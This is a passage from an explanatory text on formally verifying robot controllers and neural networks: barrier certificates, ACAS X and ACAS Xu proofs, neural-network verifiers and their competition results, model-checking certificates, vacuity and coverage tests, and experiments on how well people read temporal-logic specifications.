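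One approach computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after each short interval. Suppose a robot starts somewhere between 0 and 0.1 metres along a corridor and drives at 1.9 to 2.1 metres per second. After one second, it must be between 1.9 and 2.2 metres along. In models with curved paths, the tool encloses the exact set in a simpler shape, such as a box, which adds states the robot cannot reach. If the enlarged set does not touch an obstacle, the robot is safe for that period. If it does, the collision may be real or come from the enlargement, so the tool has to repeat the calculation with smaller steps or a tighter shape.

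The enlargement at one step also feeds into the next. Over a long period the set can become so large that it proves nothing.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can establish safety for unlimited time without following the motion. Suppose the state x changes according to the differential equation x′ = f(x). A barrier certificate is a smooth function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
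- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 for every state in the region under consideration.

The expression ∇B(x) · f(x) is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. If it is never positive, B cannot increase, so a system that starts with B ≤ 0 cannot reach a state where B > 0. This is the continuous counterpart of an inductive invariant.

Consider a robot at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v and braking at a constant rate b. Its equations are d′ = −v and v′ = −b. The unsafe states are those in which it reaches the wall while still moving. A suitable barrier is

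B = v²/(2b) − d

which is the stopping distance minus the distance left. If the robot reaches the wall with v > 0, then B > 0. During braking, the rate of change of B is (v/b)(−b) + v = 0. So if the robot begins to brake with at least its stopping distance left, it stops in time.

A real controller makes decisions only at intervals. If it may accelerate at rate a for up to T seconds before its next decision, it needs room for that motion as well as for braking from the higher speed it will then have:

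d ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)

For a robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared and accelerate at 1, the first term is 1 metre. A decision interval of a tenth of a second raises the required distance to 1.31 metres. Mitsch and colleagues used conditions of this form to prove their robot controllers safe.

Checking a proposed barrier is usually easier than finding one. Researchers have therefore begun to train neural networks to serve as barriers for systems that are too complicated to analyse by hand. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) includes these learned barriers among the methods for verifying robot controllers that are themselves neural networks. Training only makes the three properties likely, so a verifier must still prove that they hold for every state.

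### A proof about aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, that advise pilots or unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Its designers modeled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process (MDP), calculated which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each state, and stored the results in a large lookup table. The calculation shows that the advice is the best available for the chosen probabilities and penalties, but not that it always prevents a collision.

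Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, asked when an advisory, such as to climb at a certain rate, is safe. An advisory is safe if the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot who receives the advisory accelerates up or down by at least a stated amount until reaching the advised rate. Under these assumptions, they derived formulas for the positions and speeds at which each advisory is safe, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove the formulas correct for all continuous values.

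They compared the lookup table's entries with the formulas, which is a mechanical task, rather than attempting a proof about the table itself. They found states in which the version they examined gave advice that the theorem did not support. In such a state, the aircraft may come too close if the pilot keeps following that one advisory. The conflict does not show that they will, because the system can change its advice a moment later. Jeannin and colleagues later proved results for a weaker condition, which requires only that some later advisory can still prevent the near-collision. The theorem also does not cover an intruder that turns or climbs, as an actual pilot might well do.

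### Neural networks as constraints

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace an early version of its table, which used a lot of memory. Each network receives five numbers describing the encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. It computes a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

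Each of a network's 300 neurons computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and passes on y = max(0, x), a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). In logic, this is a choice between two cases:

(x ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (x ≥ 0 ∧ y = x)

To verify a property, the engineer combines these conditions with the equations for the weighted sums, a description of the permitted inputs and the negation of the required output. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds for all permitted inputs, including those between the values a tester might try.

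Once a solver has fixed the case for every neuron, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and these are easy to solve. But 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear problems, to put off this choice. The solver lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLU conditions, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues used it to prove some properties of the ACAS Xu networks and found counterexamples to others. One property they checked was that the network does not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all networks.

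Most current tools begin with **bound propagation**. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the property to prove is that its output, h₁ + h₂, never exceeds 1.5. The simplest version of bound propagation calculates an interval for each neuron from the intervals of its inputs, then does the same for the output. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2, which does not prove the property. The interval is too wide because the calculation does not use the fact that the two neurons cannot both be positive.

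Linear bounds retain some of this connection. When x is between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2, as a graph of the two functions shows. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1, so the property holds. A tool can calculate such bounds quickly for every layer of a large network on a graphics processor.

When the linear bounds are too loose, the tool uses **branch and bound**. It splits the problem in two, for example into the inputs for which a certain neuron is zero and those for which it is positive. Each half has tighter bounds. In the small example, even plain intervals are enough after one split. If x ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0, and if x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. The tool keeps splitting the parts it has not settled until it has proved the property for all of them, found a counterexample or run out of time.

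### Results of the 2025 competition

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares these tools. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the best tools have converged on linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and scores zero if it gives no answer. The organisers convert the points so that the best tool on each of the 16 main benchmarks receives 100.

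| Tool | Score out of 1,600 | Problems solved | Faulty results, strict rule | Faulty results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The two rules differ in how they treat counterexamples that barely break a property. The scores and the numbers of solved problems follow the strict rule. SobolBox searches by sampling, and its developers acknowledge that its "verified" answers are not proofs.

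ACAS Xu has become an easy benchmark. Four of its ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original analysis took from seconds to days per problem and did not finish some. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

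Tools can also check learned safety certificates for small systems. One benchmark contains control tasks with two to six state variables, and the certificate's conditions must hold throughout a bounded state space. The tool α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving half the certificates correct and refuting the other half. Another tool, CORA, gave a wrong answer on one problem.

The number of parameters in a neural network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. It solved 62.5 per cent of the problems on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. It often ran out of time on these, even though the images were only 32 pixels wide and each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its range. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed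 the transformer benchmark, had removed the easiest problems and most of those with a known counterexample, so the percentage is weak evidence about typical images.

### From single decisions to whole encounters

The ten ACAS Xu properties concern single outputs of a network. But an aircraft receives a sequence of advisories, and each turn it makes changes the inputs for the next advisory. Every advisory can look reasonable on its own while the sequence leads to a collision. Verifying the whole encounter requires a closed-loop analysis, which combines the networks with the motion of both aircraft.

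Bak and Tran (2022) carried out such an analysis in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They first considered a modified system that rounds positions and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks. The networks then have finitely many possible inputs, so a program can evaluate them all. The program started from states in which the aircraft collide and worked backwards, collecting the states from which the networks' advice could have led there. If this search ends without reaching any possible start of an encounter, the modified system is safe.

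Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also let the aircraft collide. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory, ideal turns and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions would have limited the value of a safety proof, but they make the collisions more convincing, because the networks failed under favourable conditions. The result applies to public networks that approximate an early prototype, and does not show that ACAS Xu as later developed is unsafe.

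Checking more properties of single outputs might not have revealed these collisions, because an engineer would need to know in advance which advice is wrong in each situation, and that depends on what the aircraft do next.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers can give wrong answers because of rounding. Computers usually represent fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 1 + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000, so (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Different processors may add a network's terms in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines. A verifier that models the network with exact arithmetic, or doesn't properly account for its own rounding, may prove a property that the running network lacks.

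Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker could systematically exploit floating-point errors in verifiers. They found images that a trained classifier got wrong even though a verifier that was supposed to be exact had certified them as safe. They also constructed networks whose weights caused another type of verifier, based on approximate bounds, to give wrong results. Such errors may be rare for ordinary inputs, but people often use these verifiers to rule out deliberate attacks, and an attacker can search for inputs that cause them.

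Rounding also affected the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but satisfied it on another, so they published a second set of scores that accepted a counterexample if it came within a millionth of breaking the property. Under these scores, more "verified" answers counted as wrong. On one benchmark of 200 image problems, NNV claimed to verify 190 and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 problems received both answers. NNV had no penalties and came first on that benchmark under the strict rule, but had 19 faulty results and came last with the tolerance. Some of those properties may hold by a very small margin on one machine and fail on another.

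Verifiers also have ordinary programming errors. These are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult problems, so a wrong "verified" result looks the same as a right one unless some tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to make mistakes on a few chosen inputs and behave well on most others. Standard attacks rarely find these inputs, but they are known to exist, so a verifier that declares such a network safe must be wrong. The original collection had 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

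The 2025 competition included 50 problems of this type, all with counterexamples. NeuralSAT declared 12 of them verified and CORA 18. Under the strict rule these answers still earned points, because the organisers did not use the known solutions in scoring. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50. Its own developers had proposed the benchmark, however, so its perfect result is weaker evidence than it would be for an outside team. The benchmark returned with an additional type of network in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal that tools should have to supply a proof with every "verified" answer. (Proof assistants can have bugs too.)

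### Properties about camera images

The inputs to the ACAS Xu networks are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe "an aircraft straight ahead and approaching" by giving a range for each number. A camera image may consist of more than a million numbers, and no one has a formula for the images that show a pedestrian in the road. Writing an exact one would mean solving the recognition problem that the network is for. A verifier therefore has no precise set of inputs on which to check a property such as "if a pedestrian is in the road, the car brakes".

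Most verification of image networks starts from a particular picture and tries to prove that small changes to its pixels don't affect the network's answer. One benchmark in the 2025 competition comes closer to robotics by moving a camera through a room, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A proof about a picture of one pedestrian does not cover a different pedestrian, or the same one a step further on. Nor does it show that the network's answer for the original picture was correct. On a traffic-sign benchmark, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved none of 45 properties and found counterexamples to 43, which suggests that a verifier can be useful for showing that a network is fragile even when few of the properties hold.

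Another approach uses a second neural network to generate the images given to the network under test. In a competition benchmark about driving, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control other variations, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks whether the network under test estimates the distance almost correctly from the picture. The property now concerns five numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and three tools solved all 21 problems. A similar benchmark covers an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. These proofs apply to every picture the generator can produce from the permitted inputs. They apply to a real camera only if the generator can produce the camera's pictures from those inputs, which nobody has a way to prove.

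Engineers can also leave the pixels out of the model. They measure how often the vision network makes each type of mistake on test images, and put these rates into an MDP as probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe work that did this for mobile robots and for a system that monitors whether a driver is paying attention. The result depends on how well the test images represent real use, and on how strongly mistakes in successive images are correlated. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in one image out of a hundred. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰. If the misses happen because the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat, the network may well miss the same person in all ten images, so the chance of ten in a row is close to one in a hundred.

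## What the checker reports, and how a pass can be empty

A model checker that reaches a verdict reports either a failure or a pass. It prints a counterexample for a failure, but many checkers print only a single word for a pass.

### Reading a counterexample

A counterexample is a table with a row for each variable and a column for each step. Most of its entries may have nothing to do with the failure. In *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009) describe how engineers at hardware companies read such tables in RuleBase, IBM's commercial model checker. The engineer who checks a circuit usually did not design it. Before looking for the bug, she needs to know at which step the formula failed and, if it combines several conditions, which of them failed. In one example, a formula about six signals fails at cycle 12, but the trace continues well past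 that point because the checker extended its search 20 steps at a time.

Beer and colleagues use a counterfactual test to pick out the entries that mattered. They check whether the failure would have happened if an entry had been different. The idea comes from philosophy. They trace the problem of causation to Hume, and *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) cites David Lewis's 1973 paper on the subject.

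The warehouse robot without its warning light provides a short trace to test. The requirement is G ¬(crossing ∧ occupied), and the counterexample has two steps:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot crossing | no | yes |
| Aisle occupied | no | yes |

Changing either entry at step 1 to "no" removes the violation at that step, but changing an entry at step 0 to "yes" does not. The two entries at step 1 are therefore the causes.

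The simple test misses causes when a failure has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the robot must also switch on a lamp and a beeper whenever it crosses, and a trace shows it crossing with both off. Turning on only one of them does not repair the trace, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Beer and colleagues therefore adapt a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An entry is a cause if, after some change to other entries, the formula still fails but would stop failing if that entry were changed too. Once the beeper is on, turning on the lamp repairs the trace, so the lamp being off is a cause. By the same reasoning, the beeper being off is also a cause.

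Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so RuleBase uses an approximation whose running time grows linearly with the length of the trace and the size of the formula. It puts a red dot on each entry it identifies as a cause of the first failure. In one small example with nested "until" operators, it marked one entry too many. Beer and colleagues say from experience that the dots make counterexamples substantially quicker to understand. They support this with worked examples but did not time any users.

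The method uses only the trace and the formula, which makes it fast but limits what it can explain. In the aisle example, both dots are at step 1, but the design flaw is at step 0, where the robot decides to cross based on an observation that will soon be out of date. The test also involves a trace in which the robot stays put at step 1, although its rule always sends it across after it sees a clear aisle. The dots show where the property broke, but the engineer still has to find out why the system behaved that way.

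Other methods do use the model. One method searches for the run that satisfies the property and differs least from the counterexample, and reports the differences. For the aisle robot, this is a run in which the robot crosses and nobody walks in, so the person appears to be the cause. But one could equally blame the robot for not looking again. The designers' repair addressed both by giving the robot a light and assuming that people would respect it. People still have to decide which of the alternatives listed by a causal analysis should have happened.

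### Certificates for a pass

A pass concerns every path, so no single trace can demonstrate it. A checker can instead produce a certificate, a record of the reasons for its verdict that a separate, simpler program can check. For safety properties this is usually an inductive invariant, the kind of condition that property-directed reachability (PDR) searches for. To prove a property P, an invariant Inv has to meet three requirements:

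- **Start:** every initial state satisfies Inv.
- **Step:** every move from a state that satisfies Inv leads to a state that satisfies Inv.
- **Property:** every state that satisfies Inv also satisfies P.

For the aisle model that stores the warning light as a separate bit, PDR arrived at this condition:

Inv = ¬(crossing ∧ occupied) ∧ ¬(waiting ∧ clear ∧ light off)

The model has eight combinations of robot, aisle and light, and five of them satisfy Inv. The table gives every move out of these five.

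| State that satisfies Inv | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Waiting, clear, light on | Crossing, clear, light off |
| Crossing, clear, light off | Waiting, clear, light on; or waiting, occupied, light off |
| Waiting, occupied, light off | Waiting, clear, light on; or waiting, occupied, light off |
| Crossing, clear, light on | Waiting, clear, light on |
| Waiting, occupied, light on | Waiting, clear, light on; or waiting, occupied, light off |

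The system starts in the first of these states, and every next state in the right-hand column also appears on the left, so the start and step requirements hold. The property requirement holds because the first half of Inv is the safety property. The system can never reach the last two states in the table, but the check includes them because it examines single moves without determining which states are reachable.

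A program can run each of the three checks without searching through the system's behaviours. *Sockeye* (2025) describes a tool for hardware models based on reference manuals. Its users run the three checks separately and must then conclude for themselves that the property always holds. When the tool's developers reviewed each other's models, drawing this conclusion took only a small fraction of the effort.

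The invariant for the aisle is also informative to read. Its second half, that the robot never waits beside a clear aisle with its light off, is the reason people stay out when it moves. But a checker does not search for the most informative invariant. A list of the three reachable states would pass the same checks, and a reader would have to work out why the light matters.

Certificates for real designs are much larger. In *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that a typical certificate was 1.74 times the size of its circuit. The biggest had more than seven million gates, for a circuit with fewer than 2,000. A person reading one gate per second without a break would need 81 days to read it. A program checked it in under 15 minutes, less time than the model checker took to produce it.

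Some certificates are not meant to contain readable statements. In *Neural Model Checking*, Kroening, Pal and Tautschnig train neural networks to serve as certificates for LTL properties of hardware. They train each network on random runs of the design and then check it by symbolic reasoning. The reason for the verdict is therefore a set of network weights.

### The competition's rules

The Hardware Model Checking Competition began in 2007 and first required certificates in 2024, for safety properties of circuits described gate by gate (the "bit level"). According to its website (HWMCC, 2025), the 2025 competition also required counterexamples for "word-level" designs, which describe operations on whole binary numbers.

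| Track in 2025 | If the property fails | If the property holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-level safety | Counterexample required | Certificate required |
| Bit-level liveness | Counterexample required | No certificate required |
| Word-level safety (two tracks) | Counterexample required | No certificate required |

An answer counts only if a separate program validates the evidence for it. To validate a counterexample, the program simulates it on the circuit. A certificate for a pass takes the form of a second circuit, called a witness circuit, with a property of its own. Five checks, each a question for a SAT solver, connect the two circuits:

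1. Every starting state of the original corresponds to a starting state of the witness.
2. Every move of the original corresponds to a move of the witness.
3. The witness's property implies the original property.
4. The witness's property holds in all its starting states.
5. No move of the witness can break that property.

The last two checks establish an inductive invariant of the witness, and the other three show that the result also holds for the original design. Because the witness is a separate circuit, it can have extra parts or leave out parts of the original design that don't affect the property.

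The rule exposed many errors. According to Froleyks and colleagues, all of the model checkers produced some invalid certificates when the organisers tested them on random circuits before the 2024 event. Their developers then fixed many of the bugs. In the competition itself, 44 of 1,536 certificates (counterexamples and witness circuits combined) were still incorrect. Eight of these were supposed counterexamples to properties that other checkers had proved. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that 9 of 992 certificates for passes were incorrect that year, as were 30 of 2,013 counterexamples. An incorrect certificate fails to support the verdict, but the verdict may still be right.

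Validation added only 34 per cent to the total running time of rIC3, the 2024 winner, which still beat the 2020 winner on the older competition's hardware. The organisers also ran an older champion, super-prove, outside the 2025 ranking. It solved 255 of the 330 bit-level safety problems, but only 80 of its answers counted, mainly because it gave no certificates for its 167 passes.

Liveness properties need a different kind of certificate, because an inductive invariant shows that the system stays within a set of states but not that it makes progress. One way to show progress is to find a number that keeps decreasing until the desired event happens. *Accepted Papers*, from CAV, a leading verification conference, lists a paper by Froleyks, Yu and others on liveness proofs for hardware, so the missing requirement may soon be added.

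### Vacuous passes

A property can have a valid certificate and still hold for the wrong reason. Suppose a mistake in the aisle model leaves the aisle permanently occupied. The robot starts out waiting and never moves, so it never crosses while a person is in the way, and G ¬(crossing ∧ occupied) holds. "The robot is waiting and the aisle is occupied" is an inductive invariant that passes all three checks. The liveness requirement G F clear → G F crossing also holds, even though the robot never crosses, because the aisle is never clear.

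A property passes vacuously when it holds only because the situation it describes never arises in the model. Formulas of the form "whenever A happens, B follows" are particularly prone to this because they are true in any model where A never happens. In the first model of the household robot at Hertfordshire, for example, the doorbell never rang, so any requirement about what the robot does when the doorbell rings would have passed, whatever the robot's rules were.

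A checker can detect many vacuous passes by changing the formula. It replaces one part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the check again. If the formula still holds, that part made no difference to the verdict. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection in these terms, as a search for properties that hold and could be made stronger without failing. The results for the aisle are as follows:

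| Formula | Working model with the light | Aisle always occupied |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬(crossing ∧ occupied) | holds | holds |
| G ¬crossing ("occupied" replaced by "true") | fails | holds |
| G ¬occupied ("crossing" replaced by "true") | fails | fails |

In the faulty model, the second formula reveals the problem. The robot never crosses, so whether the aisle is occupied doesn't affect the result. In the working model, each replacement makes the check fail, so both parts of the formula matter.

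The test also gives an engineer an example run to inspect after a pass. When G ¬crossing fails in the working model, the checker prints a counterexample in which the robot waits, sees a clear aisle and crosses it. This run satisfies the original property and shows the property applying to an actual crossing. RuleBase provides such runs, called witness traces, for formulas that pass, and marks them with the same red dots it uses for counterexamples. A witness trace does not prove anything about other runs, but an engineer who cannot get one knows the pass needs explaining.

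Engineers can also write checks of this kind by hand. The CTL formula EF crossing, which holds if the robot can cross at some point, fails in the model where the aisle is permanently occupied. Hand-written checks take little effort, but they only cover situations that somebody thought of. The replacement test works through a formula's parts automatically.

### How common they are

In 1997 a team at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, which included Beer and Ben-David, reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings. The figure summarises the team's experience with first runs on hardware, before engineers have corrected the obvious mistakes, and it may be quite different for robots. But a vacuous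 pass looks exactly like a genuine one, so even a much lower rate would be a reason to test every pass.

A later paper, *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every detected case of vacuity a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also take a lot of computation to check, so a user may wait a long time for results that don't interest her.

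A vacuous pass can be harmless. Suppose the warehouse adds a fallback requirement that if the robot is ever crossing while a person is in the aisle, it must brake at the next step. In the working model this passes vacuously, because the design prevents the robot from ever crossing while a person is in the aisle. The replacement test would give the same result if a modelling error had ruled out that situation, so an engineer has to find out which is the cause. The fallback also remains untested, so the proof doesn't show whether the robot would brake if a person ignored the light.

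One requirement can also make another vacuous before anyone has built a model. If the robot must never enter the aisle during the day shift, a rule that it must sound its horn when it enters during that shift can never apply. Either the second rule is superfluous or its author expected exceptions to the first. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* examines this kind of conflict between formulas and notes that it is not obvious how to define vacuity without a system to check them against.

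### Changing the model

Vacuity tests find parts of a formula that have no effect. Coverage tests look for parts of the model that no formula constrains. The usual method is to make a small change to the model, called a mutation, and check all the properties again. If one of them fails, the specification covers the part that changed. If they all still hold, the system could behave in the changed way and the checker would not detect it.

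Here are four mutations of the working aisle model, with the same assumption that nobody enters while the light is on:

| Change to the model | Safety: G ¬(crossing ∧ occupied) | Liveness: G F clear → G F crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The robot crosses without looking | fails | holds |
| The robot never crosses | holds | fails |
| The light is always on | holds | holds |
| The robot waits 100 steps beside a clear aisle, with its light on, before each crossing | holds | holds |

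The reckless robot and the idle one fail the specification, but the other two pass. If the light is always on, the people in the model never enter the aisle, so the robot goes back and forth safely. Real people would probably start ignoring the light within a day. The slow robot keeps everyone out of the aisle for 100 steps at a time, but still crosses infinitely often.

Both mutations suggest a requirement that the designers left out, that the light must not stay on for two steps in a row: G ¬(light ∧ X light). The original model satisfies it and both mutations break it. The vacuity test would also have exposed the always-on light, because the aisle is then never occupied and G ¬occupied holds. It would not have exposed the slow robot, because people still use the aisle between crossings and the robot still crosses.

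A mutation that violates no requirement doesn't always call for a new one. It may not matter which side of the aisle the warehouse robot waits on, and a specification that leaves this open gives the designers some freedom. A specification could instead fix every signal at every step, so that any change would be detected, but it would then be close to a second copy of the design, with much the same opportunities for error. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes a trade-off between how abstract a specification is and how much detail it gives about the system.

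Backup parts can also mislead a simple coverage test. Suppose the robot has two sensors that each detect people perfectly, and it stays put if either detects someone. Disabling one sensor in the model breaks no property, because the other still works, so the test classes both sensors as uncovered. Under the definition of cause used for the lamp and the beeper, both sensors matter, because disabling one breaks the safety property if the other is already disabled. Beer and colleagues cite work by Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman that refines coverage in this way and measures how much each part contributes.

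Both kinds of test start from what people have already written down. Replacing parts of a formula can't reveal a missing formula, and mutations can only alter what the model contains. The slow robot led to a new requirement because the model happened to include the light and the passing of time. Suppose the robot's waiting place is in front of a fire exit. The aisle model has no doors, so no mutation can block one, and every test in this section would still give the same results.

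## Whether people can read formal specifications

A person who read the warehouse robot's specification and pictured the robot at work might notice the blocked fire exit that the vacuity and coverage tests missed. Many researchers describe temporal logic as interpretable and expect people to be able to check specifications this way, but in experiments volunteers, students and even researchers have often misjudged short formulas.

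### An untested claim

Much of this research uses signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time intervals to the operators of LTL. The formula G[0,10] (speed < 1) means the speed stays below 1 throughout the first ten seconds, and F[0,10] (battery > 90) means the battery level exceeds 90 at some moment in that period. Some programs infer STL formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour, and their developers describe these formulas as rules that a person can read.

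The case for calling such formulas interpretable is that every symbol has a defined meaning, that the formulas are often short enough to print in a paper, and that anyone who knows the logic can translate them into English. A deep neural network may contain millions of numbers, and nobody can say what most of them stand for. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, had to reconstruct part of this argument, because the papers that rely on it seldom spell it out. They quote a formula from a paper on learning STL from data:

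(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃)

Here φ₁ is G[470,491] (z < 1.69), φ₂ is G[473,490] (v ≥ 3.31) and φ₃ is F[473,491] (y < 10.54). In English, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must be below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491. The translation is exact, but a reader can't tell from it whether a machine that satisfies the formula is safe. The formula doesn't restrict what happens before time 470.

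Siu and colleagues searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social-science research in support, but none used that research in its method, and none of the 25 tested the claim on anyone besides the paper's authors. The claim may still be true, and a single query in one database will have missed some papers.

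### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues then tested the claim themselves, by asking people to read a robot's rules and decide whether the rules were good enough. A smaller version of the task shows what this involves. A robot starts in one corner of a grid of nine squares. At each step it moves to a neighbouring square, though not diagonally, or stays where it is. Its owner wants it to reach a charger in the opposite corner within six steps and never to enter the middle square, where the floor is wet. The specification is

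F[0,6] at charger ∧ G[0,3] ¬on wet floor

The two shortest routes that satisfy the formula run along the edges of the grid, and both are acceptable. But the second half of the formula covers only the first three steps, so the robot can wait in its corner for two steps, drive onto the wet floor at step 4 and reach the charger at step 6. Of the 102 six-step routes that satisfy the specification, 32 enter the wet square. The specification is therefore invalid, in the sense that a robot can obey it and still do something its owner did not want.

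In the experiment, a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from a pool of 60. A case consisted of a map and an STL specification for the blue team's plans, and the participant chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
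- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from formal-methods research groups that the experimenters had emailed. They first read an explanation of the game and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each received five dollars plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorer received a bonus of 25 dollars.

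On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33 per cent, so participants did learn something from the specifications. Half the cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would average 50 per cent, though participants didn't know the proportion. Someone who recognised a specification as invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit, so the 45 per cent somewhat understates how well people could separate valid specifications from invalid ones.

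The specifications appeared in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English text, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but they were not significantly more accurate with it. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle, because the English version had none. Errors increased slightly with the complexity of the formula, but not significantly. The formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer ones.

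Participants were much better at judging valid specifications, which they usually got right, than specifications that allowed the blue team to lose, which they usually got wrong. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may stop looking once they have found one plan that wins. In the small grid, such a reader would picture the robot driving along the edge and approve the specification. This error is worse for safety than rejecting a valid specification, because it lets a dangerous one through.

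### Confidence among the experts

Siu and colleagues asked participants to rate their familiarity with formal methods on a five-point scale. Some participants counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic, so the experimenters lowered ratings that a participant's explanation did not support. After this correction, 13 people still had a rating of 4 or 5.

Familiarity helped, but its correlation with the score was a modest 0.28, and scores within the familiar group varied widely. The 13 people in this group were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

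If this holds more generally, asking experts how sure they are would do little to identify the specifications that need a second look. But 13 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference in confidence, and nobody tested their expertise directly. The experiment is stronger evidence that experts make mistakes on this task than that they can't tell when they do.

### Drawing routes before answering

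A follow-up by Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, tested whether people do better if they have to work out examples. Educational research has often found that students learn more when they do something with the material than when they only read or listen. In the new game, one blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, each 43 to 97 symbols long, as either valid or invalid.

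The control group answered directly, while the other two groups had to draw routes first. A "valid" answer required three routes that satisfied the specification and won, and an "invalid" answer required one that satisfied it and lost. In one of these two groups, a runtime monitor rejected any route that broke the specification. The other group received no such feedback.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
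|---|---|---|
| Control | 62 ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66 ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67 ± 16% | 40 minutes |

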